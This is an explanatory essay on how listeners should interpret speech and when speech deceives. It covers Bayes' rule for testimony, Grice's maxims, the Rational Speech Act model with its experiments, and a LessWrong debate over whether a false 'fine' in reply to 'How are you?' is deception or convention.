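# Pragmatics and Deception: What to Believe When Someone Says They Are Fine, and When Strategic Speech Misleads

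## What a listener learns from a statement

Pragmatics is the study, in linguistics and philosophy, of how people use language in particular settings and how listeners work out what a speaker means from the words they say. Deception is, roughly, causing or trying to cause false beliefs in someone else. The two subjects overlap because listeners mostly want to know about the world, but they observe a person choosing to say something about it.

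Suppose an acquaintance asks a woman who is about to lose her job "How are you?", and she answers "fine". What should the acquaintance now believe about how she is doing, and has she deceived anyone? People disagree sharply about whether this is deception, as they did in a 2018 online argument that followed the essay *Meta-Honesty*. Some count the answer as a small deception, while others see it as a conventional reply that gives no information about how she is doing. The question about belief is easier to make precise, and the dispute about deception depends partly on its answer.

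### Hearing "X" and finding out that X

A listener who hears someone say "X" learns that the speaker said it. As Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the listener should keep the possibilities in which someone with the speaker's habits would have said "X". X may be false in some of them, and some possibilities in which X is true may drop out because the speaker would have said something else. By contrast, someone who has checked X personally should condition on X, which means discarding every possibility in which X is false and keeping the rest in their old proportions.

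Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes this form:

P(X | said X) = P(said X | X) × P(X) / P(said X)

P(X) is how probable the listener thought X beforehand, and P(said X | X) is how likely this speaker would be to say it if it were true. The denominator covers both ways in which the sentence could have come about:

P(said X) = P(said X | X) × P(X) + P(said X | not X) × P(not X)

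How much a listener learns depends mostly on P(said X | not X) in the last line, the chance that the speaker would have said X even if X were false. If it equals P(said X | X), the statement does not change the probability of X.

Take a shop assistant on commission. A customer thinks there is a 40% chance that a jacket suits him. The assistant says "it suits you" to 95% of the people whom the jacket suits and to 70% of the people whom it does not. After hearing her praise, the customer should put the probability at

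(0.95 × 0.40) / (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.38 / 0.80 = 47.5%

The assistant's praise should therefore raise the customer's confidence that the jacket suits him from 40% to 47.5%. The same praise from a friend who has nothing to sell, and who praises an unsuitable jacket only 10% of the time, would raise it to 86%. The assistant's criticism should affect him more than her praise does. If she criticizes the jacket whenever she doesn't praise it, her criticism should lower his confidence from 40% to 10%, because she rarely discourages a customer from buying a jacket that suits him.

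A salesperson's commission is an example of pressure to deceive, which is any reward for a false answer or penalty for a true one. The penalty can be as slight as an awkward silence. A customer who discounts the salesperson's praise for a product because of the commission is exercising vigilance, which means adjusting how much he believes a statement based on the speaker's competence, interests and goodwill.

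Laplace worked through several versions of this calculation in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). In one, someone draws a number from an urn that holds a thousand, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that it is 79. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that 79 really came up is 9/10, the same as his general truthfulness. But if he has staked money on 79 and would gain credit if people thought it had come up, he might pick 79 one time in nine when he deceives. The probability then drops to 9/120, or 7.5%, because he is more likely to tell this particular falsehood, even though his overall rate of deception is the same.

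Things other than a motive can also have this effect. In another of Laplace's cases, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white, and the same witness announces white. A deceiver who has seen a black ball can only lie by saying white, so the probability that the ball is white is just 9/1008, a little under 1%. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, distinguishes the two kinds of case. An outcome that is improbable only because it is so specific, like a single number in a fair lottery, does not lower the credibility of a witness who reports it, but other improbable outcomes can. Even then, the report may be substantial evidence for what it states. The witness's report of a white ball, for example, raises the probability of white almost ninefold from 1 in 1,000.

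### When the speaker says only true things

Learning that someone said X is different from learning X, even when the listener knows that the speaker never says anything false, because the speaker still chooses which true things to say.

Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, discuss a puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer truthfully does so. If a conditions only on the fact that the named prisoner will die, his chance of execution seems to fall from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears. This is absurd, since he already knew that at least one of the others would die. If the jailer picks at random when both b and c are doomed, a's chance of execution stays at 2/3. But if the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can, a can infer from hearing "c" that the jailer had no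 choice, so b will live and a himself will die.

Suppose a speaker says only true things. A listener who hears U can then ignore all this and treat hearing U as simply learning that U is true if and only if the speaker was equally likely to say U in every situation where U holds. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and Grünwald and Halpern show that it holds fairly rarely.

Yudkowsky's example shows the size of the effect. A coin favours either heads or tails by two to one, and both kinds of coin are equally likely at the start. After ten flips, someone truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth came up heads. If she had decided in advance to report those three flips whatever they showed, the probability that the coin favours heads rises to 8/9. If she always reports all the heads and only the heads, the same report implies that the other seven flips were tails,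 and the probability falls to 1/17.

A listener can still learn from what an interested party says. Yudkowsky imagines a "clever arguer" selling a box that may contain a diamond, who must tell the truth but can leave facts out. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and this box has one, the stamp is still evidence of a diamond. The listener should also be suspicious about what the arguer left out, but less so if they already know both sides of the case.

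In practice, listeners seldom know the probabilities the formula requires. Grünwald and Halpern mention a puzzle in which a lost soldier receives directions from headquarters by radio. To update properly, she would need to consider everything headquarters might have said and when, and she could hardly have listed all of that before the call. People in conversation are in much the same position, so they rely on general assumptions about why people say what they say.

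### Accepted meaning and implicature

One such assumption is that a message has a meaning that speaker and listener both understand from the shared rules of their language. The economist Joel Sobel calls this the accepted meaning in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). "The train leaves at four" has the same accepted meaning whoever says it and for whatever reason, even if the speaker doesn't mean it or the listener doesn't believe it.

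People regularly convey more than their sentences conventionally mean. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the most influential account of how they do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006) describes his starting point, the cooperative principle, which is that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. For example, a cooperative passer-by who is asked for directions to the station describes the route and leaves out the history of the building. Grice spelled out the principle in four maxims.

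| Maxim | What a cooperative speaker does | What a listener can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Gives as much information as the exchange needs, and no more | A professor says "some students have passed": not all of them have |
| Quality | Says only what she believes and has adequate evidence for | A colleague says "the lift is broken": he believes it, and has some reason to |
| Relation | Keeps to what is relevant | Bill, whom Alice has asked to the cinema, says "I have to work": he is not coming |
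| Manner | Is clear, brief and orderly | A witness says "he locked the door and left": he did so in that order |

The examples of the professor and the cinema come from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*. In both, the listener infers something that the speaker conveyed without saying it, which Grice called implicature. His own best-known example is about a man who has taken a job at a bank. When the listener asks how the man is getting on, a friend replies that the man likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison seems irrelevant, but she has no reason to think that the friend has stopped cooperating. She therefore looks for a belief that would make the remark relevant, and infers that the friend thinks the man is the sort of person who might give in to temptation. The friend can see that she will reason this way and does nothing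 to stop her, so he has implicated that the man is that sort of person.

A speaker can also cancel an implicature. She can say "Some students have passed; in fact, all of them have" without contradicting herself, whereas "All the students have passed; in fact, one failed" is a contradiction. Whether something can be cancelled is one test that distinguishes what a speaker implicated from what she said.

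In terms of Bayes' rule, the maxims are assumptions about how likely a speaker is to say a given sentence in a given situation. Quality makes P(said X | not X) small, because a speaker who follows it says false things mainly by mistake. Quantity makes a speaker who knows that everyone passed unlikely to say only that "some" did. But Grice's pattern of inference assumes that the listener has no reason to doubt the speaker's cooperation, and pressure to deceive is such a reason. The cooperative principle also refers to the accepted purpose of the exchange, so it is debatable whether answering "fine" breaks a maxim. The woman who is about to lose her job has broken the maxim of quality if the purpose of "How are you?" is to find something out, but it is much less clear that she has broken any maxim if the purpose is to exchange greetings.

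### Cheap talk and common knowledge

Economists study the same problem in terms of incentives. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". A job applicant who says "I work well under pressure" is engaging in cheap talk, because the applicant gives up nothing by saying it and is not bound by it, and the interviewer cannot check it on the spot. A reply of "fine" to an acquaintance usually fits the definition too.

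Whether such talk can carry information depends on what each side expects of the other. Economists study this by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing only its own way of speaking or interpreting. If shop assistants praise every jacket and customers ignore all praise, that is an equilibrium, but the praise conveys no information. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two assumptions they say economists have sometimes made, that talk generally leads to efficient results and that nobody should ever believe it. They point out that people share most information through ordinary, informal talk.

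A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If two colleagues each receive a private message that their office will close, both know about the closure, but neither knows that the other does. If their manager announces it to both in the same room, it becomes common knowledge. Similarly, everyone can know that "fine" is an unreliable answer without that being common knowledge.

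### Lying, misleading and deceiving

These three words overlap a good deal in ordinary use, and philosophers have tried to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) examines the traditional definition, on which to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. A girl who tells her mother "I didn't get any homework today", knowing that she did, has lied even if her mother doesn't believe her. Philosophers dispute whether the intention to deceive is necessary. Sobel's definition leaves it out and requires only that the speaker believe the statement false in its accepted meaning.

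Misleading someone means leading them towards a false belief, often with a true statement. For example, a man might be selling a car that he bought last month and knows was in a crash before he bought it. If a buyer asks about accidents, he might say, "I've never had so much as a scratch in it".

Deception is broader than lying and doesn't require words. A householder can deceive a watching thief by packing a suitcase as if for a holiday. On the traditional definition, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, so an attempt that fools nobody is not deception. Sobel looks instead at the beliefs the speaker expects to produce. Roughly, a message is deceptive if it leaves the listener further from the truth than some other message the speaker could have sent.

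These differences determine how people judge the woman who answered "fine". Some see the exchange as a convention in which the question is no longer meant literally, so she misleads nobody who knows the custom. A rival view ties the meaning of any signal to what it makes probable, so the meaning of "fine" depends on how often people say it when they are well and how often when they are not. Others distinguish lying from deceiving. They judge the lie by the accepted meaning of her words and the deception by what happens to the listener's beliefs, so she could have done either without the other. The views disagree about what fixes the meaning of her answer, whether her intention counts or only the answer's effect, and whether someone who half expects a false answer can still be deceived by it.

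## How listeners interpret speakers who want to inform them

The sentence "some of the apples are red" suggests "not all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger and the speaker chose the weaker word. *Signal to Act* (Franke, 2009) traces the usual explanation back to John Stuart Mill. Mill wrote in 1867 that someone who hears "I saw some of your children to-day" may infer that the speaker didn't see them all, because she would probably have said so if she had. He added that this holds only if she knew whether the children she saw were all of them.

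The condition matters because the listener can't infer "not all" from Grice's maxim of quantity alone. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* explains that the maxim lets the listener conclude only that the speaker doesn't believe all the apples are red. She might believe that some are not, or she might not know. The listener must also assume that she is informed.

### The Rational Speech Act model

In 2012 the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, now known as the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) defines the model's three layers one at a time.

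At the bottom is a literal listener, who takes every sentence in its accepted meaning and assumes that it is true. He treats hearing "X" as finding out that X. If u is the sentence and s is a possible state of the world, his beliefs after hearing u are

L0(s | u) ∝ P(s) × Truth(u, s)

Truth(u, s) is 1 if sentence u is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is always to scale the results so that they add up to 1.

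Next comes a speaker who knows the state and wants the literal listener to believe in it. She chooses each sentence with probability

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(s | u) − C(u)))

C(u) is the penalty for using a sentence, such as its length. The speaker's rationality, α, is how reliably she picks the most useful sentence. When all sentences have the same penalty, the formula reduces to L0(s | u) raised to the power α.

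Finally, a pragmatic listener reasons back from the speaker's choice to the state:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s)

This is Bayes' rule again, with S1(u | s) as the chance that the speaker would say u in state s. Here that chance follows from an assumption about what the speaker wants, whereas in the shop assistant example it came from her habits.

### Working through the apples

Suppose there are two equally likely states, one in which some but not all of the apples are red and one in which all of them are. The speaker can say "some" or "all", the two words take equal effort to say, and α is 1.

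"Some" is true in both states, so the literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only if all the apples are red, so hearing it leads him to give that state a probability of 1.

If all the apples are red, "some" gives the true state a probability of 1/2 and "all" gives it a probability of 1. The speaker scales these numbers to add up to 1, so she says "some" 1/3 of the time and "all" 2/3 of the time. If only some are red, "all" gives the true state a probability of 0, so she always says "some".

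When the pragmatic listener hears "some", he weighs the two states by how likely each was to produce that word:

P(all red | "some") = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = (1/6) / (4/6) = 1/4

The probability falls from the literal listener's 1/2 to 1/4 because the speaker is three times as likely to say "some" in one state as in the other.

The more rational the speaker, the stronger the inference. In this example the probability that all the apples are red is 1/(2 + 2^α), which is 1/6 when α is 2 and 1/10 when α is 3. It approaches zero as α grows, because a speaker with a very high α practically never says "some" when she could say "all". As α approaches 0, she chooses almost at random among the true sentences, and the probability approaches 1/3. Even then, "some" is evidence against "all red", because if all the apples were red she could also have said "all".

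The listener's prior beliefs also matter. Suppose he was 90% sure that all the apples were red, while the speaker imagines a literal listener who considers the two states equally likely. With α at 1, hearing "some" should lower his confidence to 75%, so he draws the inference but still thinks that all the apples are probably red.

Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment by Judith Degen and others in which John throws 15 marbles into a pool and Kevin, who was watching, says that some of them sank. Participants inferred that not all of them sank, although marbles almost always do. Degen proposes that such an odd remark leads listeners to revise their assumptions about the situation and suppose that these marbles might sometimes float.

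### When the speaker has seen only part of the evidence

Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested Mill's condition. They gave short scenarios to 50 people recruited online. In one, letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside, and today she has received three. Participants bet on how many of the three contained checks, dividing $100 among the possible answers. Laura then told them on the phone that she had looked at one, two or all three letters, and that some of the letters had checks inside. Participants bet again, and also bet on whether Laura knew the exact number.

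The RSA model needs a small change when the speaker is unsure of the state. She weighs each sentence by its average usefulness over the states she considers possible. Suppose Laura has opened two of three letters and found checks in both. She can't say "all", because the third letter may be empty, so she says "some". She would also say "some" if only one of the two had contained a check, so the listener learns very little from it about whether all three letters contain checks.

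The bets followed this pattern. When Laura had looked at every letter, participants bet far less on three checks than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, these bets did not differ significantly.

A second experiment, with another 50 people, replaced "some" with number words and tested a finer prediction. If Laura has looked at two of the three letters and says that one of the letters has a check inside, she presumably found exactly one, since she would have said "two" if both had checks. She hasn't seen inside the third letter, so the total should be one or two but not three. Participants bet more on one than on three, but not significantly more on one than on two.

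With α at 3.4, the model's predictions correlated closely with the average bets (r = 0.96). For individual participants, the median correlation was 0.75. In the apples example, an α of 3.4 would put the probability of "all red" at about 8%.

There are reasons to trust the overall pattern more than the correlation of 0.96. Goodman and Stuhlmüller chose α and the assumed share of letters with checks to fit the same bets they then used to test the model's predictions. Many participants also doubted that Laura's knowledge was as limited as she said. When she had looked at two letters, participants bet an average of $34.80 that she knew the exact number. The main analysis excluded anyone who bet less than $70 on the expected answer to that question, which removed 21 of the 50 responses in this condition. *Numeral terms and the predictive potential of Bayesian updating* (Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl,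 2021) criticizes both the fitting and the exclusions. However, the fit was almost as good (r = 0.95) when Goodman and Stuhlmüller restored the excluded responses and let the model allow for each participant's doubts. *Looking forward* (2025) makes the more general complaint that RSA models tend to have many adjustable parameters, or ones that are hard to interpret psychologically.

Later experiments support the claim that the inference weakens when the speaker has incomplete knowledge, but not that it disappears. Zhang, Bergen and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives*, found this effect in all four of their preregistered experiments. In the first, participants gave "not all" an average probability of 61.9% when the speaker had seen everything and 40.4% when she had seen only part.

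Zhang and colleagues also varied the words that the speaker tended to use. If Laura often uses numbers, she would have said "two" if she had found two checks, so her "some" suggests that she found only one. In the second experiment, the speaker's habit of using numbers raised the average for "not all" from 45.4% to 52.3% when she had partial knowledge, but made little difference when she had full knowledge. Only two of the four experiments clearly showed this difference, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect of knowledge itself.

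Results in Polish are more mixed. In *Investigating cross-linguistic differences in the pragmatics of scalar terms*, Skoczeń and Smywiński-Pohl repeated the experiment with the word "niektóre" and found that participants still inferred "not all" when the speaker had seen two of the three objects. The participants seem to have ignored being told that the objects "almost always" had the property. The same thing happened in one of two later experiments with number words, but the model correctly predicted the unusual answers once the researchers gave it the beliefs participants had reported beforehand. The other experiment matched the original results.

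### Does anyone reason about a literal listener?

Nobody in a real conversation expects to be taken literally all the time, and *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) argues that the literal listener has no useful place in Grice's reasoning. Grice's speaker addresses someone who will work out what she means, whereas the speaker in the RSA model chooses words for someone who attends only to their accepted meaning. Unger and Buschmeier would therefore call the RSA speaker naive rather than pragmatic. They accept that the model suits simple games in which players use a few words to pick out objects, but they think ordinary conversation is radically different.

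In one of their examples, a woman turns down an invitation to supper by saying "I've eaten". The listener has to narrow this to "I've eaten supper this evening" for it to explain her refusal. They think he works out what she said and what she implied together, without using a bare literal meaning at any stage. They favour relevance theory, an account by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson in which a listener tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is as relevant as he expected.

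One reply is that the literal listener is only a convenient way of writing the model. If he considers all states equally likely, Scontras and colleagues show, the speaker's formula can do without him:

S1(u | s) ∝ Truth(u, s) × Informativity(u)^α × Economy(u)^α

Informativity is 1 divided by the number of states in which the sentence is true, which gives 1/2 for "some" and 1 for "all", the same numbers as before. The three factors correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. Grice's own explanation of "some" also depends on "all" having the stronger accepted meaning, since otherwise the listener could infer nothing from the speaker's choice of "some".

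Modelers can also add layers so that the speaker addresses a pragmatic listener. Schwarz does this in *RSA models of scalar implicature* to explain why "this coat has pockets" suggests more than one pocket. He follows the linguist Benjamin Spector in assuming that "a pocket" and "pockets" are both true of a coat whether it has one pocket or several. The first pragmatic listener takes "a pocket" to mean just one, because the speaker could have said "several pockets". A more sophisticated speaker anticipates this and says "pockets" when there are several, so the listener at the next level takes "pockets" to mean more than one.

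These replies work for "some" and "all", whose accepted meanings are clear from the start. They are less effective for "I've eaten", because the listener must first work out what the woman is claiming. Some extended RSA models let him infer the intended meaning and the state of the world together, for example when he judges how much an elephant or a backpack must weigh to count as "heavy". Unger and Buschmeier acknowledge that one such model comes close to relevance theory. Their objection therefore counts against the basic model as a general account of comprehension, but it does not undermine the inference from "some" to "not all".

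### Why an informative speaker never says a false "fine"

The truth factor in the speaker's formula is 0 for any sentence that is false in the speaker's situation. A speaker whose only aim is to inform therefore never says anything she knows to be false if she has something true to say.

Suppose the woman who is about to lose her job can answer "fine" or "not great", and wants only to tell her acquaintance how she is. A literal listener who heard "fine" would rule out her actual situation, so she says "not great", whatever the value of α. A pragmatic listener who expects such a speaker would treat "fine" as proof that the speaker is well. In Bayes' rule, P(said "fine" | not fine) is 0, and nothing in the basic model can raise it.

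In *(RSA)^2*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) prove the matching result that the listener gives zero probability to any interpretation the accepted meaning excludes. If someone says "the weather is amazing" during a blizzard, the listener has to conclude that the speaker means it.

In the standard version of the model, a speaker who is unsure of the facts follows an even stricter rule and never says anything she thinks might be false. Scontras and colleagues point out that Goodman and Stuhlmüller computed their predictions with a looser rule. Their speaker imagines one of the states she considers possible and describes it, so what she says may turn out to be false. The looser rule can't account for "fine" either, because the woman knows how she is.

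### Hyperbole and irony

People say false things harmlessly all the time, and several extensions of the model allow for this. One of them, by Justine Kao and colleagues, assumes that the speaker may want to answer only one question about the situation. If q is that question and q(s) is its true answer in state s, the speaker's formula becomes

S1(u | s, q) ∝ exp(α × (log L0(q(s) | u) − C(u)))

Suppose a man says he paid a million dollars for a coffee, and he wants to convey only whether he is annoyed about the price. A literal listener would believe the figure and correctly conclude that he is annoyed, so the man would succeed in conveying what he wanted. The pragmatic listener knows that no coffee costs a million dollars and infers that he wasn't trying to report the price. Most likely, he paid more than usual, perhaps $7 instead of $3, and resents it.

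Kao and Goodman extended this to irony by having the listener also infer how strongly the speaker feels. When someone in California says "it's terrible out" on a beautiful day, the listener infers that the speaker feels strongly about the weather and likes it.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues model a listener who does not consider the speaker's feelings. He works out what the sentence would mean if the speaker were being literal, ironic or hyperbolic, and weights each interpretation by how likely it is in the context. During a blizzard, he gives most weight to irony and takes "amazing" to mean terrible. They compared the model with people's interpretations of remarks about the weather and about prices, such as an electric kettle that costs $10,000. It matched those interpretations at least as well as the models based on feelings did.

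None of this is enough to explain "fine". The man with the coffee wants his listener to see through the accepted meaning, and the listener can because he knows roughly what coffee costs. The woman's acquaintance has no such clue. She could plausibly be fine, and she isn't inviting him to conclude the opposite.

A modeller could instead assume that "How are you?" stands for a different question, such as whether the two of them are on friendly terms. A false answer can then be harmless. In one of Schwarz's examples, a customer asks for apple juice in a shop that has only orange. A seller who cares only about answering the question briefly would say "we have none", meaning no juice at all, rather than the longer "we don't have apple juice". Her answer is false, but the customer gets the right belief about apple juice. Schwarz rules out such answers by giving the speaker a strong preference for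 the truth. With that preference, the woman would say "not great, how are you?", which is just as friendly and only a little longer.

A speaker who says "fine" instead of giving a true answer needs some reason other than informing the listener. Modellers can give her polite aims as well as informative ones, or persuasive aims. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) argues that following Grice's maxims is rarely enough to achieve persuasive aims.

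A modeller could instead change what the speaker is allowed to say. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), which deals with sentences like "it's raining, but I don't believe it", replaces the truth factor with a norm for the speaker's type of speech act and leaves the literal listener unchanged. If the norm for returning a greeting permits "fine" however the speaker feels, the woman can say it without breaking any rule of the model. But this assumes that such a norm exists, which is what people dispute about "fine".

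## Is a false "fine" a deception or a convention?

The example of the woman who is about to lose her job comes from a 2018 argument in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Meta-Honesty* on the web forum LessWrong. Jessica Taylor, who posts there as jessicata, used it to argue that a false "fine" is a mild form of deception. Said Achmiz and a commenter called gjm answered that saying "fine" is a custom, and that people who follow it are not reporting on their lives at all.

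Yudkowsky's post is about honesty more broadly, and it starts from a strict rule against saying anything literally false where people are likely to go on believing that you mean it. He follows this rule in most situations but had never urged it on others, because it requires quick thinking in conversation. A fast talker can answer "How are you?" with "Getting along", while a slower one has to choose between "Horribly" and an awkward silence. The rule also fails in extreme cases, such as when the Gestapo asks about Jews in the attic. *Meta-Honesty* instead proposes that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and completely honest whenever someone asks in what circumstances they would lie. They may still lie occasionally, but should be willing to defend every exception in public.

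"Fine" was only an illustration in the post, but commenters discussed it at length. One wrote that even someone with a policy of unusual honesty may find some things worth lying for, but that this is not one of them. Achmiz thought it was among the few things most clearly worth lying about.

### The case for deception

Taylor pointed out that models of informative speakers don't predict a false "fine", whereas pressure to deceive would produce one. The Rational Speech Act model supports the first claim, and Achmiz accepted it too. He denied that someone who answers "fine" is trying to inform anyone, or that the other person expects to learn anything. Because the model doesn't predict a false "fine", we can't treat it as an ordinary informative remark, but the model can't show whether the speaker is hiding something or doing something else, such as greeting someone.

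Knowing why people say "fine" when they aren't helps us decide whether it is a deception or a convention. Taylor predicted that it would be awkward if the woman said she was about to lose her job and be poor for a while, because this would contradict a story both people are keeping up, in which things are fine. The acquaintance can relieve the tension by saying that another job will turn up, which restores the story, or by agreeing that the news is bad and offering to help. If he only agrees that it is bad, some of the tension remains.

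In Taylor's terms, the custom works against "clarity", a state in which everyone can see how the people involved are handling information. When there is clarity, people can ask each other how they are and get either a true answer or an open refusal, and everyone soon knows when things are not fine. Friends can then work out what would help, and a group can look into a crisis. Taylor didn't think clarity was always desirable. For example, someone the police are questioning about drugs has good reason to avoid it. But she considered working against clarity much the same as deceiving.

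Ben Hoffman, who posts as Benquo and largely agreed with Taylor, had already described the attitude she had in mind. In *The engineer and the diplomat*, Benquo (2016) imagines a group of people questioning someone who has to think hard about the answers. At an engineering conference, a colleague would assume that something good was happening and leave them to it, but at a diplomatic conference, an ally would want to break it up at all costs. Hoffman thinks most people see most conversations as more like the diplomatic one. If so, "fine" is a convenient way to prevent a probing conversation.

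This is a comparison rather than evidence, and readers criticized it. The commenter Randaly was confident that diplomats don't behave like this, because close attention to an ally's proposals is a good sign unless the ally is likely to answer badly. Another, eukaryote, recognized the urge to interrupt but gave kinder reasons for it. The questioner may be inflicting an intense conversation on someone who can't gracefully leave, and bystanders may feel they have to share personal stories in return.

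gjm objected to the idea of clarity itself. Two people could exchange bank balances and recent medical histories whenever they met. This would be clearer than the present custom, yet few people would want it, and it seems unfair to accuse them of working against clarity because they don't do it. The example shows that a custom can leave information out without being designed to suppress it. However, people who keep their bank balance private don't recite a false one. Taylor's idea of clarity has room for refusals, so silence about money meets her standard and a false "fine" does not.

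The trouble is that refusing to answer "How are you?" is rarely a way of keeping a secret. Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Meta-Honesty* under the name "Glomarization", which means refusing to confirm or deny something whether or not there is anything to conceal. It works only if people also refuse when they have nothing to hide. Suppose that one acquaintance in five is not fine, and that all of those people reply "I'd rather not say", as do 5% of the people who are fine. A listener who hears this reply should put the probability that the speaker is not fine at

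0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 0.20 / 0.24 = 83%

Refusing to answer would hide the woman's trouble only if contented people refused about as often as she did, and they have little reason to. Taylor's standard is therefore harder for her to meet than it first appears. Saying "getting along" would hide her trouble better, but only if people also say it when they are well.

Benquo added that the custom burdens the person asking. If he said "How are you?", people would hear a social nicety, so he couldn't ask the question in the plainest terms available. Another commenter, Raemon, replied that "How are you actually?" pretty much works. Benquo agreed that this was only a small inconvenience on any one occasion but thought it added up over many conversations. Achmiz had no difficulty asking his close friends how they really were, and suggested that someone who treats a sincere question as a greeting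 may not want to answer it. The custom therefore seems to make asking a little harder without preventing it. It can also make asking more conspicuous, because "How are you actually?" implies that the asker suspects something.

### Honesty as a reputation and as a habit

Taylor thought that a false "fine" usually does slight harm to both speaker and listener, and that for most people this matters little. She was much stricter with anyone who wants a reputation for unusual honesty. Such a person has to tell the truth even when it is uncomfortable, as George Washington does in the invented story about the cherry tree. She asked why anyone should expect a person who gives in to slight awkwardness over a minor truth to withstand a lot of it over an important one.

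Achmiz took her to be saying that people who give a false "fine" will go on to lie about important things, and she replied that he had misquoted her. Her claim was that someone who lies whenever the costs and benefits favour lying at least as much as they do with "fine" will lie about a good deal that matters, because many important truths are no more awkward to tell. She allowed that someone might instead be making an "unprincipled exception" for greetings. Benquo suggested that Achmiz had a principled exception in mind. Achmiz agreed, and added that the rule against lying had never covered greetings.

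Taylor's conditional claim is hard to dispute, but it is doubtful whether it describes many of the people who say "fine". One commenter on *Meta-Honesty* pledged to say false things in empty social exchanges but to tell only the truth if pressed. If a listener knows that a speaker follows this rule, he learns almost nothing from her "fine", but he loses very little because he can ask again and trust her answer. Under meta-honesty, he can also learn her rule by asking whether she would say "fine" when she wasn't. She would damage her reputation more by claiming never to say anything false and then giving a false "fine". It would take research to show whether people who do this also lie more often about serious things, and nobody in the exchange offered any.

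Taylor also suspected that routinely saying false things trains people, to some extent, to stop distinguishing truth from falsity. She admitted she had no strong case for this and was relying on her own experience. Yudkowsky thinks the opposite habit, asking of every sentence "Is this statement actually and literally true?", helps people notice their own distortions.

Benquo came closest to a trial when, after reading the comments, he spent a weekend moving towards what he called radical honesty. He reported that he stopped blocking out his suffering and noticed how much grief and fatigue he felt. He said that talking about this sometimes upset people, but also let him negotiate with them in better faith. This is one man's account of a few days, and he changed far more than his answer to "How are you?".

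Checking for literal truth may also not have the effect Yudkowsky describes. Zack Davis notes in a reply to his post, *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, that words have many uses depending on context. A commenter called Yosarian T had unintentionally supplied an example, arguing that "I'm fine" is almost always true in the narrow sense that the speaker doesn't urgently need a doctor. The woman could reason this way and pass the check every time without becoming any more aware of how she was.

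### The case for a convention

According to gjm, "fine" is deceptive only if the speaker expects the listener to take it to mean that her life is going well. People don't generally expect that, because both are following a script. gjm conceded that "fine" may still suggest that things are not at their worst. Someone who wants to know how a friend is doing asks a less stereotyped question, and gets an answer if the friend trusts them enough. Another commenter compared "fine" to a password, which shows only that the speaker is following the normal rules of conversation.

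Taylor agreed that a false sentence isn't dishonest if it is common knowledge that the speaker doesn't intend it as a true statement, as with actors in a skit. She doubted that this is true of people who say "fine", and compared them to advertisers, who in her view deceive even though almost nobody expects them to tell the truth. gjm replied that the script is common knowledge because everyone knows people are likely to say "fine" even when they are doing badly. But everyone knowing this is not enough to make it common knowledge.

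The comments cast some doubt on whether people share a single understanding of the script. For gjm and Achmiz, the exchange is a greeting. Another commenter thought "How are you?" more often invites conversation, and that the expected reply is small talk about one's day. A third thought people silently replace the question with another, such as "Do you need assistance?" or "Is there anything I should know?". When his knee hurts, he says "I'm fine" if the listener has no use for the information, but mentions the knee if it matters to what they are doing.

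If the exchange is a greeting, the woman's "fine" is neither true nor false. If the acquaintance is asking whether she needs help, her answer can be false, and probably is, since she is about to lose her income. She could defend it by saying that she needs nothing from him in particular, but he has no way of knowing she meant that.

A statement doesn't become honest just because the listener doesn't expect it to be true, either. As another comment on *Meta-Honesty* pointed out, if a rule forbade only the falsehoods people will believe, a notorious liar would qualify as honest whatever he said. Supporters of the convention view need to say that the two people agree on the purpose of the exchange, and that this purpose doesn't include giving information.

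Achmiz had three other explanations for the awkwardness Taylor described. The first was a desire for privacy. The second was that people guard against changes in power, since what someone knows about another person can affect their relationship. He thought the custom protects whoever is already weaker. The third was the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", a nickname for the belief that people become responsible for a problem once they have had anything to do with it. One commenter imagined greeting someone and hearing for five minutes about a dead aunt, a broken-down car and a dog that needs surgery. He said he would fall silent, wondering whether he was now obliged to help.

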